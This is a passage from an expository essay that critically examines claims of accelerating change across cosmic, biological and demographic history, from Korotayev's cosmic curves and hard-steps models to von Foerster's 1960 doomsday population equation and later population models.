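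The thesis is harder to apply to the rest of history. "Density" can refer to mass, energy flow or computing power, and these do not always rise together. A white dwarf, the burnt-out core of a star like the Sun, is far denser than the star was, but Chaisson considers it much simpler. Using energy more densely can also conflict with using it more efficiently, since a device that does the same work with less energy has a lower energy rate density. Human society has also spread across the planet and increased its total energy use, even as its computers have shrunk.

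The absence of visible aliens is weak support for Smart's thesis, because we would see none whether they had turned inward, died out or never existed. The foundation says that "science has yet to validate" the processes it describes. Even if Smart is right about the direction, his thesis gives no rate for the inward movement, so it cannot be used to predict a date.

### The slowing of early cosmic history

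The universe changed fastest at the beginning, although Smart and Chaisson both present acceleration as a feature of cosmic history. In the Journal of Big History, Korotayev lists the main transitions since the Big Bang, six of which happened within the first second. The table gives a selection.

| Time after the Big Bang | Transition |
|---|---|
| 10⁻³⁶ seconds | The universe begins to expand extremely fast |
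| 10⁻⁵ seconds | Quarks begin to form protons and neutrons |
| 10 seconds | Atomic nuclei begin to form |
| 370,000 years | Atoms have formed throughout the universe |
| 150 million years | The first stars appear |
| 1 billion years | A second generation of stars takes over |
| 9.2 billion years | A third generation, to which the Sun belongs, takes over |

The slowdown is well understood as a result of how the universe cooled. Heat breaks up complex structures, so the universe had to cool enough before quarks could form protons, and cool further before nuclei could capture electrons. Early on, its temperature was inversely proportional to the square root of its age. The universe had to become four times as old for its temperature to halve, so each new threshold took longer to reach.

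Korotayev fitted a curve to the rate of these transitions and obtained

y = 0.549/x,

where x is the number of years since the Big Bang. R² was 0.999996. He describes the result as a perfect symmetry with the accelerating hyperbolas for life on Earth, since one rate falls with distance from a singularity and the other rises on the approach to one.

The paper then concedes that the correlation "seems too good" and follows from the definition of the rate. Korotayev assigns each rate to the middle of a cosmic epoch. If an epoch's starting time is very small compared with its end time, T, its length is almost T and its midpoint, x, is about T/2. The rate, 1/T, is then about 0.5/x. Any list of events spread this widely would give nearly the same curve.

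A second test in the paper numbers the transitions and checks for a constant ratio between them. In the best fit, each comes about 40 million times later than the one before. On Earth, the time left before the singular date shrinks to about a third at each step. These ratios are very different, so the two sequences are similar mainly in the form of the equation.

Korotayev also compares how the rate of change depended on energy. In the early universe, it was proportional to the square of the radiation energy, while on Earth it was proportional to the square root of world energy production. He sees this as another symmetry, but the first quantity is a temperature and the second is the amount of energy people produce, so the match between the exponents has no obvious physical meaning. He ends by asking why such different mechanisms produce such similar curves. Cooling imposed the slowdown on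 matter from outside, whereas he attributes the acceleration on Earth to feedback, in which more complex systems take less time to reach the next stage. Much of the similarity probably comes from how he calculates the rates.

Panov, LePoire and Korotayev (2020), in *The Twenty-First-Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective*, deal with the slowdown by dividing history into two "arms": a decelerating one, in which matter and energy formed galaxies, stars and planets, and an accelerating one, in which life, humans and civilisations developed. LePoire, who also models history as a series of energy-based S-curves, compared the two patterns in a 2014 talk.

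The division fits the evidence better than a single curve does. Most of the familiar graphs don't show this because they start after the period when change was fastest. Panov's list begins with the origin of life, Kurzweil's version of Modis's list with the Milky Way, and Chaisson's curve with the first galaxies.

But accepting two arms means giving up the claim that one law of acceleration has operated since the Big Bang. The acceleration is then limited to life on one planet, over the last 4 billion of the universe's 13.8 billion years. Its pace is also disputed. Panov's acceleration factor is 2.67, but other authors in the Journal of Big History use factors of 4.67 and about 15 to arrange their milestones.

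The two-arm account also implies that the governing pattern has already changed once, from a process driven by cooling to one driven by reproduction and selection. Extending the second arm to the date of a predicted singularity assumes that the pattern will not change again before then. That assumption needs support from the mechanisms of life and society, because the long cosmic record contains a reversal.

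## Acceleration in biological evolution

Palaeontologists can study the pace of evolution without a list of milestones by counting the kinds of fossil animals from each geological period and checking whether the number rose faster and faster. The record is good enough for this from about 540 million years ago, when animals with shells and skeletons became common. Geologists call the time since then the Phanerozoic.

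### A hyperbola for marine life

*Phanerozoic marine biodiversity follows a hyperbolic trend* (Markov and Korotayev, 2007) compares exponential, logistic and hyperbolic growth models with fossil counts of marine genera (groups of closely related species). The hyperbolic model, in which the number of genera grows at a rate proportional to its square, fit the counts much better than the other two.

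They later did the same for species and for life on land. The table compares the R² of the exponential and hyperbolic fits.

| What they counted | R², exponential | R², hyperbolic | Singular date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marine genera | 0.46 | 0.85 | 37 million years from now |
| Marine species | 0.51 | 0.91 | 35 million years from now |
| Genera on land | 0.86 | 0.94 | 29 million years from now |
| All genera | 0.67 | 0.95 | 30 million years from now |

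For marine genera the curve is

N = 183,320/(37 − t),

where t is the time in millions of years, with zero at the present and negative numbers in the past. N rises from about 320 genera 542 million years ago to about 4,950 today. The first doubling takes about 290 million years, the second 145 million and the third 72 million.

The hyperbolas fitted to Modis's and Panov's milestones reach their singularities in 2029 and 2027. A hyperbola for biodiversity cannot do so at those dates, because the number of genera would then have had to increase tenfold between 10 million and 1 million years ago. Even if life has diversified hyperbolically, its curve does not support a singularity in the 21st century. The biodiversity curve also describes a number of genera, while the milestone curves describe a rate of events. Bellina and colleagues, who explain hyperbolic growth by the recombination of existing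 elements, object for the same reason to equating the curve for world population with the one for milestones.

In a companion paper, *The dynamics of Phanerozoic marine animal diversity agrees with the hyperbolic growth model* (2007), Markov and Korotayev propose a positive feedback in which more genera worldwide mean more genera in each local community. Richer communities are more stable, because when one species declines, others can take its place. This lowers the extinction rate of genera, so their total number grows faster.

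Their data support this only in part. The net increase in genera follows the square of their number more closely than the number itself, but growth sped up for different reasons at different times. From 252 million years ago, fewer genera died out, as the feedback requires. In the last 66 million years, growth sped up mainly because new genera appeared more often. Markov and Korotayev suggest a second feedback to explain this, in which new species create opportunities for others. The overall shape of the curve depends mostly on the average growth rates of three geological eras, which three successive exponentials could also describe.

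Mass extinctions also complicate the hyperbolic model. Under the hyperbolic law, losing half the genera doubles the time left before the singular date. When most marine species died out 252 million years ago, the fitted curve was about 290 million years from that date, so losing half the genera should have delayed it by another 290 million years. Markov and Korotayev treat extinctions as fluctuations around the trend and argue that communities became more complex after each crisis. However, exponential growth interrupted by mass extinctions can also produce a curve much like the fossil one.

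### The better record of younger rocks

Older rocks have had more time to erode or to be buried and altered by heat, so palaeontologists have more fossils from recent periods. This can make diversity appear to rise. Someone who examines 10,000 shells from a beach will usually find more genera than someone who examines 100 from the same beach.

In *Phanerozoic trends in the global diversity of marine invertebrates* (2008), Alroy, Aberhan and colleagues standardised the sampling in data on 3.5 million fossil specimens, comparing periods as if collectors had searched each one equally well. With older methods, the data showed the familiar steep rise in diversity towards the present. With standardised sampling, they showed a modest rise and no clear trend after the middle of the Cretaceous, about 100 million years ago.

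Alroy and colleagues found that diversity less than doubled between the middle of the Paleozoic, about 400 million years ago, and the Neogene, which began 23 million years ago. By contrast, Markov and Korotayev's curve rises ninefold between 400 million and 10 million years ago, and almost fourfold in the last 100 million years alone.

The correction also weakens the proposed feedback, which depends on a substantial rise in the number of genera living side by side. Markov and Korotayev cite earlier work suggesting that the biases in local counts largely cancel out, but Alroy and colleagues found that local diversity, like global diversity, less than doubled. Much of the hyperbola therefore probably comes from the thinning of the fossil record with age, which may also explain the pattern in milestone lists.

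### The major evolutionary transitions

In 1995 the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry identified eight major transitions in evolution, which they defined mainly as changes in how living things store and pass on information. In many of them, units that could once reproduce alone could afterward do so only as parts of a larger whole.

| Transition | What changed | Approximate date |
|---|---|---|
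| Molecules in compartments | Separate self-copying molecules came to share an enclosure | Before 3.5 billion years ago |
| Chromosomes | Separate genes joined up and were copied together | Before 3.5 billion years ago |
| Genetic code | DNA took over storage, and proteins most of the chemical work, from RNA | Before 3.5 billion years ago |
| Eukaryotes | Bacteria living inside another cell became part of it | 1.9 to 1.6 billion years ago |
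| Sex | Organisms needed a partner to reproduce | By 1.2 billion years ago |
| Animals, plants and fungi | Cells specialised within a body | About 600 million years ago for animals |
| Colonies | Sterile workers raised the young of others | About 150 million years ago for insects |
| Human societies | Language carried information outside the genes | Perhaps 100,000 years ago |

The gaps become shorter overall, but not at a regular pace. In Panov's ideal sequence, each event is 2.67 times as old as the next. Here the first cells, at about 3.9 billion years, are roughly twice as old as the eukaryotes, which are 1.5 times as old as sex. Sex is twice as old as animals, and animals are four times as old as insect colonies, which are about 1,500 times as old as language. The first three transitions also fall within the first billion years of Earth's history, before the longest gap.

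The very short last interval depends on a disputed entry. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, explain that biologists have since tightened the definition of a major transition. Formerly independent organisms must now combine into a new kind of individual, which human societies have not done. Naked mole-rat colonies qualify, as does the Portuguese man o' war, a floating colony of small animals. Some transitions are also hard to date because they happened repeatedly. Multicellular life arose independently more than 40 times, according to a count that Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021) cite in *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*.

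The transitions therefore make a poor timeline of progress towards humans. Mills and colleagues point out that the framework was not meant to list the milestones that human intelligence required, or even the most important innovations.

### Extrapolating genomes backwards

Genomes might provide a more direct measure of complexity. In 2013 the biologists Alexei Sharov and Richard Gordon estimated the amount of functional, non-repeated DNA in a few groups of organisms, from bacteria to mammals, and plotted it against the time when each group appeared. The points lay close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale, meaning that the amount grew exponentially, doubling roughly every 350 million years. Extending the line back to a single DNA letter put the origin of life about 9.7 billion years ago, more than twice the age of the Earth, so they concluded that life began elsewhere. Panov reached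 a similar conclusion by extending his accelerating sequence into the past.

The method has several weaknesses. The oldest organisms on the graph lived about 3.5 billion years ago, so almost two thirds of the line extends beyond the data. Early genomes may have grown much faster than later ones, in which case life could easily have begun on Earth. The graph also has only a few points, which follow the lineage leading to mammals, so the result depends on the choice of organisms as much as a milestone list does.

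Measuring the genomes is also difficult. An onion has about five times as much DNA as a person, so Sharov and Gordon counted only functional DNA. But estimates of the functional share of the human genome have ranged from less than 10% to 80%. An eightfold difference is three doublings, or about a billion years at the rate they estimated. Even if their fitted line were correct, it would not give a date for a singularity, because exponential growth never becomes infinite in a finite time.

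### Why unlikely steps should be evenly spaced

All these attempts infer the speed of evolution from the intervals between events. The physicist Brandon Carter gave a reason to doubt this in 1983. He noticed that humans appeared about halfway through the Sun's lifetime. The evolution of life and the burning of a star are largely unrelated, so one would expect intelligence to take either much less or much more time to evolve than a star lasts. If it usually took much less, we should find ourselves on a younger Earth. Carter concluded that it usually takes much more, and that observers exist only on the few planets where it happened in time.

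In his model, evolution has to pass through one or more hard steps, each with an average waiting time longer than the time available. Suppose a planet is habitable for 6 billion years and intelligence requires two steps in order, with average waits of 60 billion and 600 billion years. The chance that both happen in time is roughly

½ × (6/60) × (6/600) = 0.0005, or 1 in 2,000.

Because the waits are so long compared with 6 billion years, each step is about equally likely to happen at any time in that period. On the planets that succeed, all pairs of dates in the right order are therefore almost equally likely, and on average they divide the period into three equal parts. The first step takes about 2 billion years and the second about 2 billion more, even though it is ten times as hard, which leaves about 2 billion years at the end.

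With n hard steps in a habitable period τ, the average date of step number r is

rτ/(n + 1).

Hanson (1998), in *The Great Filter*, illustrates what happens when some steps are easy. In his example, someone has one hour to open five combination locks by trial and error, and nearly always fails. The last column gives the average times when they succeed.

| Lock | Usual average time | Average time when all five open within the hour |
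|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 seconds | 35 seconds |
| 2 | 6 minutes | 4.5 minutes |
| 3 | 1 hour | 12 minutes |
| 4 | 10 hours | 14 minutes |
| 5 | 100 hours | 14 minutes |

About 14 minutes also remain at the end. In *New Hard Steps Results*, Hanson reports that the statistician David Aldous extended the result to branching paths and to some steps that become more likely with time.

How much longer the Earth will stay habitable gives a rough estimate of the number of hard steps. Carter at first thought it would be another 5 billion years, which suggested one or two steps. Later climate models reduced this to about 1 billion, because the Sun is growing brighter. Carter (2007), in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?*, therefore raised his estimate to five, or six if life began on Mars. The table compares the six-step version with the dates he uses, in billions of years after the Earth formed.

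| Step | Average date in the model | Date on Earth |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of life | 0.9 | Before 1.0 |
| Cyanobacteria, which release oxygen | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| Eukaryotes | 2.6 | 2.0 to 2.7 |
| Sex | 3.4 | 3.3 |
| Large animals | 4.3 | 3.9 |
| Civilisation | 5.1 | 4.5 |

The dates fit the model reasonably well, but the model allows each one to vary by 0.7 to 1 billion years, so many other histories would also fit. Waltham, whose work Snyder-Beattie and colleagues review, found that up to 12 steps were compatible with the evidence.

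Carter's steps are spread fairly evenly over calendar time, while the intervals in Panov's formula keep getting shorter. Both men used the same fossil record, but Carter selected only events that he considered necessary for intelligence and extremely unlikely. This excludes most of the recent events that make milestone lists accelerate. In his model, those would be easy steps that could follow one another quickly.

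If any of the steps were hard, their dates reveal little about how fast evolution was working. *Earth as a Closed Life-Support System* (2026) makes this point about the early appearance of life, which may reflect a selection effect rather than how easily life arises. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculated how well different average waiting times for the steps fit their dates on Earth, given that observers exist, and found that even waits approaching infinity were compatible with those dates.

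Models in which evolution must pass through a series of unlikely "hard steps" can also produce acceleration under some conditions. *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions*, by Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall, adds catastrophes that undo earlier steps to such a model. If these catastrophes affect complex life more than simple life, the steps come closer together towards the present in histories where all of them are completed.

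### Changing environments as an explanation

In a 2025 reassessment in *Science Advances*, Mills and colleagues argue that there may have been no hard steps. They examine five common candidates: the origin of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, eukaryotes, animals and *Homo sapiens*. Each seems to have happened only once, which makes it look improbable, but they offer two other explanations for the apparent uniqueness.

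Some steps may have happened several times and left only one surviving lineage. For example, biologists used to think that a eukaryotic cell had turned a cyanobacterium into a permanent photosynthetic organ only once, more than a billion years ago. Then they found that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had done something very similar 90 to 140 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known, and if they had died out long ago, we would probably never have learned of them.

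The first success may also have prevented others. Early cyanobacteria could have outcompeted any rivals that were beginning to produce oxygen. The oxygen they released then destroyed the chemical conditions in which life had begun, so life could not easily start again.

Mills and colleagues explain the dates mainly by oxygen levels. The atmosphere contained almost no oxygen until 2.4 to 2.2 billion years ago, about halfway through Earth's history, and eukaryotes and animals probably could not have appeared before then. Oxygen did not settle near its present level until about 400 million years ago. People need at least 53 to 59% of that level to live permanently, and open fires need about 88%, so an industrial civilisation was impossible for the first 91% of Earth's history. On this view, humans appeared late because the planet was not suitable for them earlier.

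However, oxygen sets only an earliest possible date. It does not explain why humans appeared roughly 400 million years after there was enough oxygen for them. Nor does oxygen explain the timing of the first two candidate hard steps, and other explanations for those, such as cooler oceans, are disputed. The rise of oxygen may also have depended on a hard step. Carter suggests that sex allowed more varied organisms to evolve, whose buried remains kept carbon out of the air and let oxygen build up. Mills and colleagues say they have not disproved the hard-steps model and that evidence from other planets could help to decide. If their explanation is right, oxygen-rich atmospheres should be common on Earth-like planets that are old enough.

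In a reply, *Life Without Hard Steps?*, Hanson accepts that a changing environment could explain any single step. He objects that it would then be a remarkable coincidence for the steps to be evenly spaced, and for the typical gap to match the time the Earth has left.

The strength of this objection depends on how the candidates were chosen. According to Mills and colleagues, the gaps between their five candidates average 0.84 billion years, with a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.4 billion, or 24 to 48% of the average. Under Hanson's model, it should be at least 76%, so the candidates are more evenly spaced than hard steps should normally be. With so few gaps, this could be chance. It could also result from selection, because Hanson and the Earth scientist Andrew Watson made even spacing one of the tests for a hard step.

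### The rise in maximum complexity

The fossil record shows that the maximum complexity of organisms has risen. For a long time there were only single cells without a nucleus. Eukaryotes came later, followed by animals with tissues and organs, and eventually by animals with large brains. But life as a whole need not have become more complex. Bacteria are still everywhere, and many parasites have become simpler than their ancestors. Lowell Gustafson argues in the Journal of Big History that the field concentrates on the narrow path of rising complexity and overlooks the many systems that died out, stopped developing or became simpler.

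The maximum complexity of life can rise even if evolution has no tendency towards complexity. Life began close to the simplest form that could survive, so its descendants had much more room to become complex than to become simpler. Suppose each lineage gains or loses a little complexity at random. If the number of lineages stays constant, their spread grows with the square root of time, so the maximum rises more and more slowly. If lineages multiply exponentially, the maximum can rise at a steady rate. Feedback between species could make the rise accelerate.

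Telling these possibilities apart would require a measure of complexity that works for both bacteria and mammals, and biologists have not agreed on one. The biological evidence therefore supports a rise in maximum complexity over billions of years, but not any particular law for how fast it rose.

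## World population and its feedback with technology

World population is easier to measure than complexity, and estimates of it cover thousands of years. The field's most famous singularity date, 13 November 2026, comes from a curve for world population. Unlike the milestone curves, this one has a well-developed mechanism, in which more people produce more inventions and better technology supports more people.

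### The 1960 equation

Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot began with the standard theory of animal populations. With unlimited food and no enemies, a population grows exponentially. In a confined space it follows an S-curve, because crowding leaves less for each individual. Fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in dishes roughly follow this pattern. Von Foerster and colleagues argued that humans are different because they communicate and can form ever larger coalitions, until humanity acts like a single player in a game against nature. A larger population might then improve living conditions, so the growth rate could rise with the number of people.

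To test the idea, they collected estimates of world population and discarded any that seemed to copy one another. That left 24, from the time of Christ to 1958. They fitted the curve

N = C/(t* − t)^β

and obtained β = 0.990 ± 0.009, C = 179 ± 14 billion and t* = 2026.87 ± 5.5 years. The estimates typically differed from the curve by about 7%. With an exponent so close to 1, the curve is almost exactly a simple hyperbola.

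The decimal .87 corresponds to 13 November, von Foerster's birthday. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that the exact day was a joke and had no scientific support, given the margin of error of five and a half years.

Von Foerster and colleagues were more serious about the year. They estimated that its margin of error had shrunk from 300 years in Charlemagne's time to 110 under Elizabeth I and about 10 in their own, when the date lay only 4% beyond the end of their data. But the curve rose steeply over that short extension, reaching 27 billion people by 2020, ten times as many as in 1958.

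They also extended the curve backwards for fun. It gave 200,000 people a million years ago, which is not absurd. But it put the first human about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed, so the same law clearly cannot always have held.

In the "doomsday" paper, von Foerster and his coauthors agreed with the optimists of the day that technology would continue to feed everyone, and concluded that people would instead be "squeezed to death". To prevent this, they called for a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism that would keep the population constant at a chosen level. It would have to roughly halve the birth rate, to slightly more than two children per family. They mentioned a heavy tax on larger families as one option. TIME reported that von Foerster did not really expect an infinite population and had used the equation to attract attention. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point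 of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, also reads the paper as tongue-in-cheek. The doomsday paper's title included the condition that the population "grows as it has grown in the last two millenia".

### Replies and later checks

*Science*, which had published the paper, printed two batches of letters about it in 1961, according to Umpleby in *Papers on World Population*. Von Foerster and colleagues replied in 1962 with "'Projections' versus 'Forecasts' in Human Population Studies". Demographers use "projection" for a calculation of what follows from certain assumptions and "forecast" for a statement of what will happen. The 1960 equation is easier to defend as a projection, but a projection can't be right or wrong about the future.

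Two later letters in *Science* compared the equation with new figures. James Serrin asked in 1975 whether doomsday was on target, and in 1987 Stuart Umpleby correctly described world population in his title as "Still Ahead of Schedule". The table compares the equation with current United Nations estimates.

| Year | 1960 equation, billions | Actual population, billions |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
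| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 27 | 7.9 |

The population predicted by the formula overtook the real population in about 1995, so Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, says that the formula was right until the 1990s. Judged by growth rate, which is a stricter test, it failed twenty years earlier. The formula predicted a growth rate of 2.5% a year and rising in 1987, but the actual rate was about 1.8% and had been falling since the late 1960s. The total population did not yet reveal this failure in 1987, only because it had started above the predicted curve and had grown faster than the curve during the 1960s.

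### More people, more inventions

Von Foerster and colleagues did not say exactly how a larger population helps itself. Later authors mostly give technology as the answer. Let A be the level of technology. Better technology lets a population grow faster:

dN/dt = aAN,

where a is a constant. More people also improve technology faster, and they build on what already exists:

dA/dt = NA/C.

Each quantity appears in the equation of the other. Dividing the first equation by the second gives dN/dA = aC, which is a constant, so N and A rise in step. Integrating this and rearranging gives

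aA = N/C + 1/T,

where 1/T is a constant that depends on the starting point. If it is small enough to ignore, aA can be replaced by N/C in the first equation, and the result is the hyperbolic law:

dN/dt = N²/C.

If 1/T is too large to ignore, the result is dN/dt = N/T + N²/C. Growth is nearly exponential while the population is small and becomes hyperbolic once the N²/C term dominates. Yakovenko derives both forms from such a pair of equations, although his second quantity includes infrastructure and living standards as well as technology.

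Under the hyperbolic law, the growth rate is N/C, where N is the population. With C at 200 billion, a population of one billion should grow by 0.5% a year, two billion by 1% and four billion by 2%. Actual growth was close to these rates in the early 19th century, the late 1920s and the mid-1970s. A population of eight billion should grow by 4% a year, but the rate was below 1% when the world reached that number in 2022.

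Both equations rest on older ideas. The economist Michael Kremer argued that the number of people lucky or clever enough to discover something new grows in proportion to the population. An invention also costs the same however many people use it, so it is worth more in a larger world. The second idea comes from Thomas Malthus. In a poor farming society, a better plough or crop allows more children to survive, until the larger population uses up the extra food. Population therefore indicates the level of technology. Korotayev and Markov use this to reason that when humanity grew from 10 to 100 million, its technology must also have improved about tenfold.

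The model's assumptions are crude, since inventions have not come at a constant rate per person. A few places at particular times, such as classical Greece, Song-dynasty China and England during the Industrial Revolution, produced far more than their share. For most of history, ideas also took centuries to cross a continent, so the world was hardly one pool of inventors. The model works only if these differences average out over long periods.

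Bellina and colleagues obtain the same N² without technology, reasoning that reproduction takes two people and a population of N contains N(N − 1)/2 possible pairs. The feedback through technology is a far better explanation, because a person has only a few partners, however large the population is. If births followed the number of possible pairs, each person would have twice as many children whenever the population doubled.

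The world's population growth rate could also have risen without any feedback, except in the second half of the twentieth century. Anatoly Vishnevsky (2018), a Russian demographer, points out that the world total is a sum of fairly separate populations at different stages. Suppose ten populations of equal size are each static until they start to grow by 1% a year, at different times. The world grows by 0.1% when the first one starts and by 1% when the last one does, although no population's growth rate has risen after its start. This would explain a rising growth rate, but not why the rate would stay proportional to the number of people.

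### Kremer's tests

Kremer tested the mechanism itself in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). He first compared the world's population with its growth rate from one million BCE to 1990. If the mechanism is right, the two should rise together, and for most of that period they did. Each additional billion people was associated with an annual growth rate about half a percentage point higher. That corresponds to a C of about 190 billion, close to the 179 billion in the 1960 paper.

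This evidence is weaker than its million-year span implies. Population was tiny and growth almost zero throughout prehistory, so the prehistoric points cluster in one corner of the graph, and the slope depends mainly on the last three centuries. Estimates of prehistoric populations are also little more than informed guesses.

Kremer's other test compares separate regions rather than relying on the world total. At the end of the last Ice Age, about 10,000 BCE, melting ice raised the seas and flooded the land bridges between several parts of the world. Until then, ideas could in principle have spread between them, so Kremer assumed that they started with similar technology. Larger regions could support more people, so by his mechanism they should have invented more and reached higher population densities by 1500, just as European ships were reconnecting the world.

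| Region | Land area, million km² | People per km² in about 1500 |
|---|---|---|
| Eurasia and Africa | 84 | 4.9 |
| The Americas | 38 | 0.4 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.03 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.02 to 0.07 |
| Flinders Island | 0.001 | 0 |

The order is mostly as predicted, and technology followed the same order. Eurasia had ocean-going ships and guns. The Americas had cities and intensive farming. Australians lived by hunting and gathering, as did Tasmanians, who had a smaller set of tools. The last inhabitants of Flinders Island, between Tasmania and the mainland, had died thousands of years before.

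The comparison covers only five regions, however, and they differed in more than size. Eurasia had more wild plants and animals suitable for farming, and much of Australia is desert. Tasmania also had about the same population density as Australia, despite having less than a hundredth of the land. The comparison makes it more plausible that large connected populations innovate faster, but it does not show that the growth rate rises in exact proportion to population, as the hyperbola and its predicted date require.

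### How far back the hyperbola goes

Kremer traced the hyperbolic pattern back a million years, and the physicist Sergei Kapitza traced it even further. But others find it only in the recent past. In *Mysticism and Truth of the Hyperbolic Law*, Valentin Kononov concludes that the classic results rest almost entirely on estimates for 1650 to 1970. He argues that in other periods the population followed different laws, and phases of growth alternated with stagnation.

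Yakovenko reached a similar conclusion in a 2025 study using population data from 10,000 BCE to 2023. He found three stages before the recent slowdown.

| Period | Type of growth | Singular date |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 to 3000 BCE | Nearly exponential, about 0.04% a year | None |
| 3000 BCE to 1700 CE | Slowly accelerating | 3130 |
| 1700 to 2000 | Soon hyperbolic | 2030 |

A single curve, dN/dt = N/T + N²/C with C = 1,090 billion, covers the first two stages. Around 1700, C dropped to 263 billion, so a population of the same size grew about four times as fast. If the earlier curve had continued, the world would have about 0.8 billion people today.

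Someone in 1700 with Yakovenko's data and the right equation would have predicted a singularity in 3130. Within a few generations the predicted date was 1,100 years earlier, and the curve up to 1700 had shown no sign of this shift. The law's constant could change that much again, which matters for any forecast.

Yakovenko attributes the change to fossil fuels. From 1700 to 2000, atmospheric carbon dioxide rose linearly with population, by about 18 parts per million for each additional billion people. In his model, fossil fuels allow the population to grow, and a larger population extracts more fossil fuels. But few countries burned much coal in 1700, and China's population grew rapidly over the next century although the country burned little. New crops from the Americas, such as maize and potatoes, probably contributed to the early growth. Population and carbon dioxide also both rise with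 industrialisation, so they would tend to rise together whether or not one caused the other.

His early stages are less certain than his later ones, because nobody knows the population of 5000 BCE to within a factor of two. But the disagreement with the 1960 curve is clear even in historical times. Averages of many reconstructions put the population in 500 CE at about 200 million, while the 1960 equation gives 126 million. For 1500, the figures are 435 and 362 million. The curve fits better closer to the present, when most of the growth occurred.

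### The demographic transition

Hyperbolic population growth ended because parents chose to have fewer children. In the demographic transition, death rates fall first, as food supplies, sanitation and medicine improve. Birth rates stay high for some decades, so the population grows quickly. Birth rates then fall too, as parents see that most of their children will survive, women gain education and paid work, families move to cities, and contraception becomes available.

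In the early 1950s there were about 37 births and 19 deaths a year for every 1,000 people in the world. By the late 1960s, deaths had fallen to about 13 but births only to 34, which produced record growth of 2.1% a year. There are now about 16 births and 8 deaths. The average number of children per woman has fallen from about five to just over two.

Birth rates have halved since 1960, as von Foerster and colleagues wanted. Apart from some coercive programmes, most notably China's one-child policy, this happened without the controls they had in mind. The population continues to grow because death rates have also fallen and the large generations born earlier are still having children.

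The first of the two coupled equations failed. Technology has continued to improve, but people have become richer instead of having larger families. Kremer allowed for this in his model, in which population growth rises with income in poor societies and falls with it in rich ones. The second equation, by which more people make more inventions, may still hold. Economists who expect explosive growth therefore apply the feedback to economic output, which is not limited by a birth rate.

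Korotayev credits von Foerster with predicting the turning point. He takes the equation's main implication to be that the old pattern of growth would soon have to end, and it began to end within about a decade. But the equation did not forecast the demographic transition. It includes neither a falling birth rate nor any other limit on growth, and famine or war would also have ended the pattern. The break also came more than 50 years before the singular date, when the curve still required growth of less than 2% a year, a rate that many countries have exceeded for decades.

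### Kapitza's plateau and Yakovenko's peak

Both Kapitza and Yakovenko removed the infinity by rounding off the hyperbola. Kapitza did so in the speed of growth:

dN/dt = C/[(t* − t)² + τ²].

Long before t*, τ has almost no effect, and the population grows hyperbolically. Near t*, τ keeps the growth rate finite. The number of people added each year peaks at t* and then declines, and the population levels off at πC/τ. In 1996 Kapitza set t* at 2007, τ at 42 years and C at 186 billion, which gives a maximum increase of 105 million people a year and a final population of about 14 billion.

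The largest actual annual increase was about 90 million people, around 1990. Kapitza later moved t* to 2000, by which time the increase had already been shrinking for a decade. Yakovenko sees a deeper conflict, because the straight line for 1700 to 2000 in his graph of 1/N reaches zero in 2030, and by Kapitza's formula the annual increase should be greatest in that year.

Yakovenko rounded off the population itself:

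N = C/√[(t* − t)² + τ²].

With C at 263 billion, t* at 2030 and τ at 32 years, the population peaks at C/τ, or 8.23 billion, in 2030. It then falls as fast as it rose, to 5.8 billion in 2062. In a fuller version of his model, the population eventually settles at about 440 million.

Both formulas round off a hyperbola, but one leads to a plateau of 14 billion and the other to a steep decline from little more than 8 billion. Centuries of old data cannot be used to choose between them, because the two curves are practically identical long before t*. Their forecasts depend on the form of rounding that each author preferred. Yakovenko's formula fits the figures up to 2023 better, but because it is symmetrical about t*, it has to produce a decline that mirrors the rise, whether or not births and deaths could bring it about.

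The world's population almost certainly could not fall from 8.23 to 5.8 billion in 32 years. It would have to shrink by an average of 75 million a year, and only about 60 million people now die each year. Deaths will become more frequent as the population ages, but births would still have to nearly stop.

Yakovenko offers a reason for the turning point. On a hyperbola, the growth time, in which the population would multiply by 2.7 at its current rate, equals the time left before t*. He argues that the growth time cannot become much shorter than a human life, and in his fit it never falls below 64 years. But Kenya's population grew by almost 4% a year around 1980, a growth time of about 26 years, so human biology allows much faster growth than the world has ever had.

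### Population on 13 November 2026

On the day of the predicted singularity, about 8.3 billion people were alive, and the population was growing by roughly 0.85% a year, or nearly 200,000 people a day. For the day before, the 1960 equation gives a population of more than 60 trillion. Shendruk notes that, by the same equation, the population should have been doubling every six months by the end of 2025. Yakovenko organised a conference in Vienna for the occasion, the Complexity Science Hub's *13 November 2026 Doomsday Conference*, on the value and the nonsense of such predictions.

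The figure of 8.3 billion comes from the United Nations' 2024 projections, which combine censuses, registers and surveys with assumptions about the latest years. It could be off by a percent or two. The table compares it with the models.

| Source | Population in 2026 | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 equation | Infinite in November | Nothing meaningful |
| Kapitza, 1996 values | 8.8 billion | Levels off at about 14 billion |
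| Yakovenko | 8.2 billion | Peak of 8.23 billion in 2030, then rapid decline |
| United Nations, 2024 | 8.3 billion | Peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s |

Yakovenko's formula gives a population for 2026 that is only slightly too low, but a growth rate of less than 0.4%, under half the real rate. He used World Bank figures, which are a little lower than those of the United Nations and put the population at 8.06 billion in 2023. With about 70 million people added each year, even these figures would have passed his predicted maximum around the end of 2025, more than four years before the predicted peak. In *Imminent Peak of World Population and CO2 Emissions*, a page he last updated in February 2026, he still presented the peak as close.

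Yakovenko has a better case against the United Nations' date for the population peak. Its demographers have been moving that date earlier as birth rates have fallen faster than they assumed, and he expects further revisions in the same direction. The peak could well come before the 2080s. Unlike the curves, the United Nations' method at least follows each generation as it ages, so it shows how many potential parents there will be in twenty years.

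### Whether milestones follow population

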